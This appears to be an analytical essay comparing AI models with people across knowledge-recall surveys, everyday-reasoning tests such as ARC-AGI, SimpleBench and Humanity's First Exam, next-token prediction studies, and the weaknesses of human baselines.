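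The judge, on the other hand, can be too strict. One model described the Ramal de Braga, in Portugal, as a railway line and listed its connections, operator and length. The judge gave it no credit for the reference fact that the Ramal is a branch line. On a sample of 200 statements, the judge agreed with people 83% of the time. Even if all the disagreements had unfairly lowered GPT-5.4's recall, the correct figure would be about 43%, still well short of the models' exam scores.

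The 20 models also didn't include the newest ones. The team ran the main experiment in September and October 2026, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the strongest models it tested. GPT-5.5's score of 0.507 came from an earlier setup with a different judge, so it can't be added to the ranking. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much the best models of late 2026 would recall.

### How quickly knowledge fades with obscurity

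The earlier tests PopQA (2023) and Head-to-Tail (2024) deliberately included questions about obscure subjects. Both generated their questions from existing databases. The models of the time were much less accurate on obscure subjects than on popular ones.

A smaller BeQu experiment from June 2026 shows a gentler decline for newer models. Giordano and Razniewski measured an entity's popularity by its number of Wikidata statements. GPT-5.4 recalled 47% of the reference facts about the most popular 5% of entities and 34% of those about the least popular 62%. DeepSeek V3.2's recall fell from 47% to 35%. Llama 4 Scout recalled about 9% in both groups. This experiment also used the earlier judge, so only the differences between groups are informative. The invented example of 1,000 facts assumed a much steeper fall of 55 points.

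But even the least popular entities in BeQu have a substantial Wikipedia article, and the price of a pressed edelweiss in Zermatt in 1890 is far more obscure than any of them. LLMPEDIA includes more obscure subjects, and 43% of those sampled have no Wikipedia article, but its checks found too little evidence to judge a large share of the claims. This would be hard to avoid with any method, because rarer facts have fewer sources to check a model's answer against. The surveys are therefore least informative about the rarest facts, which exams are most likely to miss.

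### Estimating what a model hasn't said

Asking a model the same question again may bring up things it left out the first time. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used this idea to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model could name. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites. Famous results such as the Pythagorean theorem came up constantly, while others came up only once. If many theorems come up only once, the model can probably name many more that haven't come up yet.

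Ecologists estimate the number of undiscovered species in the same way, and Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used the method in 1976 to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew. Suppose a theorem comes up $\lambda$ times on average in a batch of requests, at random and independently of the others. The chance that it comes up exactly $s$ times is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^s/s!$. The chance that it is missing from the first batch but appears in a second batch of the same size is

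$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda}\right) = e^{-\lambda}\left(\lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{2!} + \frac{\lambda^3}{3!} - \dots\right)$$

Each term on the right is the chance of coming up exactly once, twice, three times and so on, with alternating signs. Let $n_s$ be the number of theorems that came up exactly $s$ times in the first batch. Adding up over all theorems gives

$$\text{expected new theorems} \approx n_1 - n_2 + n_3 - \dots$$

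If 40 theorems came up once, 15 twice, 5 three times and none more often, a second batch should bring about 30 new ones.

Li and colleagues wanted to know how many theorems would come up in 100 times as many further requests. For that many requests, the simple formula multiplies $n_1$ by 100, $n_2$ by −10,000 and $n_3$ by a million, so small chance differences in the counts would make the estimate unreliable. They therefore used a smoothed version with much smaller weights. With the setting that suited most of the models, the first three weights are about 8, −26 and 52. Ten more theorems that came up twice would still lower the estimate by about 260.

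| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share already named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 but has a higher estimated total, because more of its answers were rare. According to the paper's summary, models typically express 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. For theorems, the share ranged from 19% to 84%.

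The team tested the method by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were accurate when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible part. The reported totals require extrapolating by a factor of 100, well beyond what the test covered.

A more obvious reason not to take these totals as counts of what the models know is that they imply a Llama model with 3 billion parameters knows over six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much more capable model. Claude probably gave less varied lists. The method estimates how many theorems would eventually come up in response to a particular prompt, so it leaves out any theorem that a model could state when asked about it but would never list. Li and colleagues also note that naming a theorem isn't the same as understanding it. Their results are good evidence that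 models have knowledge that doesn't show up in a limited number of answers, but poor evidence of how much of it they have.

### A quiz about dragons

Direct questions can give a very different impression of the same models. *Introducing and Deprecating WoFBench* (2026), a half-joking blog post, describes a quiz on *Wings of Fire*, a series of children's books by Tui T. Sutherland. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write questions that would be as hard as possible for his two children and Gemini.

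| Contestant | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0 of 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.8 of 17 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 Pro | 16.3 of 17 |
| Superfan, aged 11 | 14.7 of 17 |
| Superfan, aged 10 | 5.9 of 6 |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 0 of 17 |

The quiz was saturated from the start. The younger child left for a birthday party after six questions and did not see the questions on which the older child lost the most points, so their scores can't be compared directly.

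This is weak evidence. A model wrote the questions, presumably about things it could recall. The family also consulted Gemini when unsure of an answer, which may have helped Gemini's score. The post gives no indication that the models had to answer without searching the web. Still, the quiz is a useful comparison with BeQu, where Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each recalled only about a quarter of the reference facts.

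The subject explains part of the difference, since fans write a great deal about popular books and a random Wikipedia entity rarely gets the same attention. The form of the question probably matters too. "Which tribe does this dragon belong to?" specifies the fact to retrieve, while with "tell me everything" the model has to choose what to include. Both are reasonable tests, but they measure different things. Someone who asks a model specific questions will get more out of it than BeQu's recall suggests, though a person who asks for an overview of an obscure subject, and doesn't know what is missing from it, may get as little as BeQu suggests.

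### How would people do?

None of the three surveys reports how people would do on the same task, but that doesn't matter much for measuring a model's absolute knowledge. BeQu suggests that, without specific questions, the models it tested produce about a quarter of the recorded facts about an ordinary subject, so an exam score near 90% doesn't mean a model will produce 90% of them. GPTKB and LLMPEDIA also show that models can produce many facts that no benchmark covers, mixed with an unknown number of fabrications.

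The surveys have no results for people, so they can't show whether exams overstate or understate a model's lead. Most people asked about the Donald L. Conner House would have nothing to say, so a recall of 26% doesn't show that people are still ahead. We can only guess how people would score. If an ordinary adult could state 1% of BeQu's reference facts, GPT-5.4 would be ahead by 25 points and would know at least 26 times as many of them. Compared with a local historian for each building and a specialist for each railway line, the model might well be behind.

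The surveys also don't measure how much people's recall falls as subjects become more obscure. GPT-5.4's recall was 13 points lower for the least popular entities than for the most popular ones. A test of popular subjects therefore understates the model's lead in points if people's recall falls by more than that, and overstates it if their recall falls by less. People's accuracy on obscure facts is probably close to zero, but their accuracy on popular ones depends heavily on who they are.

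Giving people the BeQu prompt wouldn't settle this by itself, because their recall would probably understate their knowledge even more than a model's does. People get tired, and hardly anyone asked about a railway line would bother to write down that it is a railway line. A fairer study would let people and models list what they know without looking anything up, then ask them directly about the reference facts they left out. Saeed and Razniewski suggest pairing open-ended and targeted prompts in this way for models, and the same design would work for people.

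## Tests built from tasks people find easy

Exams leave out what nearly every adult can do, such as counting the mugs on a table, because a question that every candidate gets right can't separate strong candidates from weak ones. Riemer and Peter call it "fundamentally misleading" to use human ability tests on AI, and this omission is one of the better reasons to agree with them.

The omission can make a model look further ahead of people than it is. On everyday tasks, a person's accuracy is close to 100%, so a model can hardly be ahead and may be behind. If the model leads on the remaining tasks, a test made up only of those will exaggerate its overall lead. Suppose that 60% of the tasks in some job are everyday ones and 40% resemble exam questions. (The numbers are invented.)

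| | Everyday tasks | Exam-style tasks | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's accuracy | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An exam would put the model 30 points ahead of people, although they do equally well across the whole job. The model's own score of 80% would still be correct for the whole job, unless the model did worse on everyday tasks than on exam questions.

### Puzzles that need no schooling

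The best-known attempt to test what exams omit is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, now runs it and says it is meant to highlight tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and one more "before" grid whose "after" the test-taker must produce. In a typical puzzle, the "before" grids have green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. In the "after" grids, the black cells inside the closed outlines have turned yellow, and nothing else has changed. The test-taker has to work out this rule from the examples alone and apply it to the last grid, with every cell correct. The next puzzle will have a different rule. People see the grids as pictures, while models usually receive them as rows of numbers,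 which may put the models at a disadvantage.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. A puzzle could therefore qualify even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed. The members of the public who took the test averaged 60%, so although the group could solve every puzzle, its average member could not. Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem with its committee of experts, though ARC-AGI-2's puzzles need no expertise.

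In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting, while the human average was 60%. The same model at the same setting had scored 53% on the first version, so how it appeared to compare with people depended heavily on which easy-looking puzzles the builders chose. At the high setting, o3 often failed to return an answer, and ARC Prize left those runs off the leaderboard. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

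The gap therefore reversed in about 14 months, and the 3.0% did not reflect a permanent limitation of language models. ARC Prize doesn't publish the puzzles it uses for its main scores, so memorized answers probably don't explain the rise. But developers can still train models on similar puzzles, and the scores alone don't show how much of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

### Two scores for the same model

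ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. The score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, reports that people can solve all the games, while the best model at release scored about 0.5%.

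Six months later, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and retries. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The other used features that OpenAI had designed for managing context, the text a model has available when it chooses its next move. A long game produces a long record of moves and results, so the harness has to keep some of it in context and shorten or drop the rest.

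The 62.7% score is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with other models. A rival tested only with the standard harness might also improve with its own developer's software, so comparing its score with Astra's 99.9% would give Astra an unfair advantage. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is also the better measure of progress since March.

There is a good case for using the higher figure to measure what Astra can do. A person who plays the games keeps their own memory throughout. If the standard harness drops something Astra needs from an earlier move, the failure doesn't show that Astra can't work out the rules of a game. Under Firestone's distinction between competence and performance, it is more like a failure of performance, as when a pianist can't play because of a broken wrist. This argument is strongest if OpenAI's features are general and also available to its customers. If engineers had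 tuned them to this kind of game, some of the credit for the 99.9% would belong to the engineers.

The choice of harness also changes how the model compares with people. OpenAI gives only the 99.9% in its launch summary and calls the result effectively human parity, because Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A reader who saw only the 62.7% would conclude that Astra was still well behind. The claim of parity is based on the number of actions and leaves out the computation used to choose each one.

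### Trick questions about everyday life

SimpleBench uses written questions to test common sense. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, it has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Freethink describes one question about vegetables whose answer depends on the fact that things fall off a plate if nothing holds them there. Other questions depend on how long things take or how people are likely to behave in a simple social situation.

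SimpleBench's creator, known as Philip from the AI Explained channel, wrote in 2024 that English speakers could score over 90% while leading models scored less than 50%. Nine people averaged 83.7% in the benchmark's own trial. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* puts this baseline above every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but that claim is now out of date.

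| Date | Top model | Score | Lead over the nine people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% | −42.0 points |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% | −7.3 points |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | −1.8 points |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | +2.9 points |

The first two rows come from SimpleBench itself, and Doroshenko reports the June score in his newsletter. The last row is less certain. It comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), the browser company Tabbit's record of the leaderboard on 8 September, which Tabbit marks as unverified because it couldn't recheck the original. The same record lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%, almost exactly the human score.

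Fable 5.1's lead is too small to show that it is better than people at these questions. According to Tabbit, each of the nine people answered 25 questions, so the baseline rests on 225 answers, and chance could move it by about five points either way. The models also get a prompt telling them that they always pick the most realistic answer, which is a useful hint on a test full of traps. The comparison is fair only if the people had a similar hint. The scores do support the claim that the best models have caught up with this group.

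The older scores suggest why the questions were hard for models. Guessing among six options would score 16.7% on average, and a model that simply didn't understand the questions should do about as well. In November 2025, GPT-4o was listed at 17.8% and the smaller GPT-4o mini at 10.7%. GPT-4o mini's below-chance score probably means that the questions steered it toward wrong options, as one would expect from trick questions. SimpleBench also suggests that GPT-4o did poorly because OpenAI had optimized it for uses such as mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning.

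The drop from Philip's 90% to the measured 83.7% also shows why builders need to check what people find easy. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reexamines an earlier claim that models understand very simple statements less well than people do. It argues that the earlier work overestimated people and underestimated models, and that both people and weaker models had trouble with questions where a reasonable reader might infer more than the text stated. If the builders' answer key marks such an inference wrong, a "simple" question may measure agreement with the builders.

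### Being right every time

Google DeepMind released a newer test of this kind on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 544 elementary prompts, some with images. In one, the model must say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter in each word on a pictured neon sign.

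The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) says the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly four times each, which is a much stricter standard than ordinary exam scoring. GPT-6.2 Astra earned credit for 92.4% of families, the best result among 18 models. On single attempts, it answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly.

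If Astra's errors were spread evenly and independently over the prompts, a single-attempt accuracy of 97.8% would mean it got all 16 prompts right in only about 70% of families ($0.978^{16}$). The actual figure is much higher, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families that it often gets wrong. Someone who could identify those kinds of task could avoid giving them to the model. Other models were less consistent. Faisal reports 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

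Human raters attempted some of the questions. According to Faisal, at least three out of four raters answered each seed question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers the questions in the final set, all four raters were right on about 63% of the seeds and one was wrong on the other 37%, so people made mistakes fairly often even on these elementary questions.

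Astra scored 97.8%, seven points above the raters' 90.8%. This is the closest comparison, but it isn't exact, because the raters' score is for the seed questions and Astra's includes the variants. Still, the selection of seeds should have favored the raters, since any question that two of the four missed was excluded from the final set.

Faisal gives no human result for the 16-answer measure, and a fair one would be hard to produce. A model starts afresh on each attempt, but a person who sees the same picture four times will remember the previous answer. A person who could start afresh each time, with 90.8% accuracy and independent errors, would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. People's errors probably aren't independent, so this isn't an estimate of how they would do, but it is a reason not to compare Astra's 92.4% with an imagined human score of 100%.

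Kelly and colleagues want to know whether people can rely on a model, so strict scoring suits their purpose. They point out that many automated jobs can use a language model only if it succeeds every time. The five best models all scored 100% on the families when one success in four attempts was enough, but averaged 85.8% when every answer had to be right. An exam that scores one attempt, or the best of several, would miss most of that difference.

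### Text and pictures

About 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam involved visual perception. Faisal attributes 31% of all errors to misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% to miscounted objects. These shares depend partly on how many prompts include pictures, but Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. Extra reasoning can't help much if the model has misread the picture.

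Epoch AI's May 2026 essay *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* describes the same divide from a test writer's point of view. For years, test writers could produce short-answer text questions that human experts could solve in a few hours but models couldn't. The essay calls this approach obsolete and suggests giving up at least one of its requirements. Test writers can use images or longer tasks, accept answers that are hard to grade, or set problems that no person has solved.

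Tests with images are still easy to write. At a staff retreat, Epoch's team bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled its parts, and gave models the instruction manual. The models had to say in which step each part first appears, and the best scored around 40%. Epoch has no strong human baseline for this task, only light experiments suggesting that people can do it in well under half an hour. That time doesn't show how accurate people are, but most people who have assembled furniture would expect to score above 40%.

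The essay still reports occasional lapses on text tasks. GPT-5.5 Pro regularly missed one question from a set of school mathematics problems, though people get that question wrong too. Some models recommended walking to a nearby carwash to wash a car. Such cases seem to the author to be getting harder to find, and he doubts that they matter much in practice, because a model working on a longer task may notice its mistake later. Kelly and colleagues would presumably worry more, since many automated jobs give the model no chance to correct a mistake. Who is right probably depends on the job. An invoice with a wrong count may go out before anyone checks it, whereas a program with a silly mistake often fails as soon as someone runs it.

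### A blind spot, or a search for failures?

In 2024 and 2025, models that did well on exams scored below 50% on SimpleBench and near zero on ARC-AGI-2. These results show that the exams had missed weaknesses that more questions about law or chemistry would not have revealed.

These tests are also heavily selected, but in the opposite direction from exams. Epoch notes that SimpleBench's questions were meant to be relatively easy for people but challenging for the models of the time. DeepMind's team started from social-media posts about silly mistakes by models, then wrote new questions and kept one only if at least one of five models made an error in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would be shocking in such a capable model. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more everyday questions that current models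 get wrong.

This is also adversarial filtering, but DeepMind's version is milder than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly every model on the panel had to fail. Five models answered each question four times, and a single error in those 20 answers was enough for the question to pass the filter. If each answer had a 97% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a question would pass about 46% of the time. The filter therefore removes questions that models almost never miss but keeps many that they usually get right.

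These tests favor tasks where $h$ is high and $a$ is low, so in the selection formula the covariance of $s$ with $a - h$ is negative and the measured lead is too small. Tasks that both people and models find easy are missing from exams, because every candidate succeeds at them, and from these tests, because the models succeed too.

Because this bias works against models, the recent results are more informative than the early ones. When models scored far below people, the builders' choice of questions could explain part of the gap. Now the best models match or beat people on SimpleBench, on ARC-AGI-2 and on single attempts at Humanity's First Exam, and selection against models can't explain that. It may even make their lead look smaller than it is. The questions were filtered mostly against older models, though, so the bias against the newest ones is probably smaller.

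Training aimed at known weaknesses could have the opposite effect. Chollet argued in 2024 that when a new kind of mistake becomes widely known, companies fine-tune their models to avoid it, and that a small change to the question can bring the mistake back. The families in Humanity's First Exam help test for this, because they include such changes and DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private. If Astra had learned to avoid each famous mistake only in its familiar form, it would be unlikely to answer all the variants correctly in 92.4% of families. The check is only partial because the kinds of task are familiar, and Google itself reports significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months.

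The effort it takes to find failures is also evidence of how common they are. Failures must be fairly common if one person can write a test in a week that defeats the best models, and they are probably rare if builders have to discard many questions for each one they keep. By that standard, the blind spot in text has become small, and much of what a new collection of text questions finds will reflect how hard its builders searched. For images, the evidence still favors a real weakness, since Epoch's team found a failure with the first piece of furniture it is known to have tried.

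## Studies that set people and models the same task

Examiners pick questions that separate candidates, and the builders of everyday tests pick questions that models get wrong. Predicting what comes next in an ordinary piece of text requires no question writer, because the text itself contains the answers. Developers train language models on this task, so it gives models an advantage over people.

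### Guessing the next token

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, gave people and models this task. They took random segments of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. A player guessed the next token, saw the right one, guessed the token after that, and so on. Because the segments were random, the covariance in the selection formula should be close to zero for any claim about this collection. The main exception is tokens that players could not enter on the website, such as line breaks. The team left these tokens, 6.3% of the total, out of the results.

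The 60 players were staff or advisers of the research lab or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 1,400 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, did better than every player.

Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%.

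Tokenization was a bigger problem for the players, who could have the right word in mind and still lose the point by splitting it into tokens in the wrong place. When the team counted only tokens that were whole words (62% of the total), the gap between people and models shrank considerably. But that filter also removes many rare proper names, which models tend to know better than people do, so it's unclear how much of the change was due to the splitting.

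### Working out people's probabilities

A first guess shows only part of what a test-taker expects. Models learn to assign a probability to every possible next token, and the usual measure of how well they do it is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{L}, \qquad L = -E\left[\log_2 h(y \mid c)\right]$$

Here $h(y \mid c)$ is the probability that the test-taker gave to the token $y$ that actually followed the text $c$. Lower perplexity is better. A test-taker who always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20.

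Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues asked for comparisons in a second experiment. A player saw a passage and two tokens, one of them genuine, and said how likely it was that the first was the genuine one. An answer of 80% means that the player considers the first token four times as likely as the second. These ratios are enough to work out the probability of the right token, because the probabilities of all the tokens $x$ must add up to 1:

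$$h(y \mid c) = \frac{1}{\sum_x h(x \mid c)/h(y \mid c)}$$

Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the" and the right answer is "mat". A player thinks "floor" is half as likely as "mat" and "sofa" a quarter as likely, and rules out everything else. The ratios add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the player's probability for "mat" is 1/1.75, or 57%.

Doing this in full would still take 50,000 comparisons per token. The team therefore used GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, to generate the alternatives, since it mostly produces likely ones. They weighted the answers to correct for how often GPT-2 would generate each token. The 54 players made 1,640 comparisons. No player made enough for a separate estimate, so the team assumed that everyone has the same probabilities.

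The players did worse than GPT-2 small. In their original post about the experiments, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the team had said that people did worse than even a two-layer toy model. Roger later wrote that the original results were slightly overstated, but he remained confident that people are far worse than the smallest models anyone uses to generate text.

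The perplexity estimate could be wrong in either direction. Using only a few alternatives makes perplexity look too low, though in a check on two models the error was at most half a bit, a factor of about 1.4 in perplexity. Players could choose from only 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring rule hard to understand, which would make people look worse than they are. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that part of the result probably reflects people's trouble with stating probabilities, so the simpler first experiment is better evidence.

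### Did the players have a fair chance?

Jacob Cannell objected, in the comments on the original post, that people and models hadn't done the same task. He argued that the brain constantly predicts incoming words without our noticing, while the game tested how well people could read a screen, deliberate and enter an answer with hardly any training. He compared this to connecting GPT-3 to a robot body, making it play the same game untrained and concluding that it was bad at predicting text. He thought the brain's predictions were probably at least as good as those of the models of the time. His indirect evidence was that people were better at reading, writing and mathematics, skills he expected to grow out of prediction.

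One reply was that a comparison doesn't have to handicap the machine, since people accept that a calculator is better at arithmetic without making it read numbers off a page. On this view, the comparison should measure how well each side does under the conditions it normally works in. Cannell answered that people need arithmetic but hardly anyone needs to guess the next token, so the game is interesting only as a sign of other abilities, and an excellent proofreader can still do badly at it.

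Another commenter questioned the step from mathematics to prediction. Much of perplexity may depend on details that make no difference to a reader, such as whether a writer chose "begin" or "start". A brain that ignored such details could understand the writer's meaning very well and still have a high perplexity.

I find the calculator reply convincing for the narrow claim.

Ordinary people with a few hours of practice are much worse than small models at guessing tokens, though their brains may make better predictions that the experiments don't observe. The results are weaker evidence of what people could achieve with more training. Programs are called superhuman at Go by comparison with players who have trained for years, and nobody has trained that long at guessing tokens. Cannell's indirect argument has also weakened since 2022, because models have caught up with people on many of the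 skills he mentioned. The same reasoning would now suggest that models predict text as well as people or better.

### Evidence from reading speed

People read predictable words faster, so their reading times are evidence of what they predict, and they don't have to learn a game to provide it. Oh and Linzen (2026) review this evidence in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. In earlier studies, the better a model predicted the next word, the better its probabilities matched people's reading times. From about 2022, the relationship reversed. Words are now more predictable to the strongest models than reading times suggest they are to people.

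Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", but many readers never learned the name or have forgotten it. Models also keep an exact record of the text they are given. When a passage repeats, they predict the repeated words with near certainty, and people don't.

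This makes Cannell's position harder to defend, because his objection to the game doesn't apply to ordinary reading. The evidence isn't conclusive, since reading speed is only an indirect sign of what the brain predicts. For example, readers may expect some city without expecting a particular one. Oh and Linzen also describe the evidence for their memory explanation as observational and preliminary.

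*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* treats the models' greater knowledge as a possible confounder in the token experiments.

The 2024 paper's point is valid when comparing how well people and models use the same facts, but when comparing only how well they predict web text, knowing more facts is part of the skill.

In the cloze task, an older method from psychology, people complete a sentence and researchers count how many chose each word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) finds that larger models match these answers better, the opposite of the recent pattern for reading times. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) suggests that the two might differ because a single considered answer may involve different mental processes from the rapid predictions people make while reading. How closely a model resembles people therefore depends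 on which human predictions researchers measure.

### Does better prediction mean better exam scores?

The smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing on MMLU, although even smaller models beat people at predicting tokens. Being better than people at predicting tokens overall is evidently not enough to pass an exam.

Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, measured how well 32 models predicted individual tokens in a large collection of natural text, including news, forums, textbooks and code. For each token, they then checked whether the models that predicted it better also scored higher on each of 88 benchmarks.

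Most tokens showed hardly any relationship. The team kept roughly the 1% with the strongest relationship and built a small set from these, adding one token at a time for as long as the predictions improved enough to justify it. The team calls this set the benchmark's signature. To test the signatures, the team left out one model at a time and predicted its score from the others. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average error was 7.5 points, compared with 18 points for guessing the other models' average score.

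With billions of tokens and only 32 models, some tokens will match any set of scores by chance. Leaving out a model guards against this only if the team chose the tokens without using that model's score. If the team used that score, the true error is larger than 0.075.

If the result holds up, a benchmark score reflects how well a model handles certain small parts of what people write. That would explain how a model can predict text better than people and still fail an exam. Wu and colleagues also found that signatures were more alike for benchmarks with the same purpose (an average correlation of 0.285) than for those with different purposes (0.087). The scores themselves were closely correlated across almost all the benchmarks and depended partly on question format, much as Desai and colleagues found. Because no people took part, the study helps to interpret a model's own score but not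 its lead over people.

### Predicting experiments and persuading people

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2024) also compared people and models on prediction, using a task closer to expert work. Each item in its benchmark, BrainBench, gives two versions of a neuroscience paper's summary, one genuine and one with altered findings. People say which is genuine, and a model's answer is the version with the lower perplexity. The models averaged 81.4% and the 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the 20% of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise, accuracy was 66.2%.

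The models clearly outperformed a strong group of human experts on BrainBench, but it is less clear what the task measures. The same research team later trained a model the size of GPT-2 small on neuroscience papers alone, and it did about as well as the experts. A model that small is very unlikely to be able to design an experiment, though one would expect a person who could predict the results to be able to. BrainBench also provides two possible outcomes to choose from, while a scientist planning a study has to think of the possibilities first.

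Persuasion has no answer key, so researchers must measure its effect on other people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) did this in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Here too the human group is much stronger than a sample of crowd workers, and donations are an outcome that charities care about. But the ratio doesn't show the absolute difference, since a tripling could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Canvassers who usually work face to face might also do worse in a medium that a model can use.

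### What is behind the human score?

A human baseline can look precise even if nobody took the test. One widely cited claim is that people have a perplexity of about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that the people behind that figure had rated how human various sentences sounded and hadn't predicted any words. Researchers fitted a curve relating such ratings to the perplexity of some weak models, then extended it far beyond the data to estimate a perplexity for people.

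In 1950, Claude Shannon used human guesses to estimate how predictable English text is, but his main subjects were just two people, his wife Mary and the engineer Barnard Oliver. Converted to tokens, his estimates correspond to a human perplexity between 7 and 60. A model with a perplexity of 20 on the same text would be well behind people if the human figure were 7 and well ahead if it were 60.

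The comparisons discussed so far use very different kinds of human figure.

| Comparison | People behind the figure | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token guesses | 60 paid players, mostly with little practice | average |
| BrainBench | 171 neuroscience experts | average |
| MMLU, lower baseline | crowd workers | average |
| MMLU, expert baseline | no experts tested | estimate based partly on 95th-percentile candidates |
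| Bar exam | real candidates | percentile, which depends on the sitting |

The bar exam had the best human data of these, because the candidates had studied for months and their careers depended on the result. But Martínez showed that even there, GPT-4's ranking depended heavily on which candidates it was compared with.

Combining people's answers can change a baseline just as much. Suppose five people each get 80% of a set of true-or-false questions right, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. A model that scores 90% beats the average person but not the majority vote, and researchers might report either 80% or 94% as "human performance".

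In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Tedeschi and colleagues examined claims of superhuman language understanding on SQuAD, a reading test, and SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks. Models had answered the full test sets, while people had often answered only a small sample. The benchmarks combined people's answers in different ways and often gave few details about who the people were or how much they were paid. Some of the official answers were wrong, which can favor a model trained on examples with the same kinds of mistakes.

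When scores are close, the small samples alone could determine whether people or models score higher. If people get 90 out of 100 questions right, chance could move their score by about six points either way, so a model that scores 93% hasn't clearly beaten them.

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) addressed problems like these with a checklist for reporting human baselines, which covers study design, recruitment, test conditions, analysis and reporting. After applying it to 115 existing baselines, they concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. The models' leads may still be real, because a carelessly measured baseline can also overstate people's ability, as the perplexity of 12 probably did.

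### "AI now beats humans at basic tasks"

In 2024, *Nature* ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks" on an article about Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on AI progress. The article said that AI systems nearly matched or exceeded people in reading comprehension, image classification and competition mathematics. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell responded in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024). Her main point was that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability isn't the same as beating them at that ability.

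Mitchell gives four reasons for caution about a system's benchmark score. First, the benchmark's questions may have been in the training data, which is called contamination. Second, even if they weren't, similar questions may have been, so a system can follow a familiar pattern without reasoning more generally. Third, a system may use a shortcut. One system learned to recognize skin cancer in photographs partly by looking for a ruler, because photographs of malignant tumors more often included one. Fourth, a benchmark score may not predict real-world performance as well for AI as it does for people.

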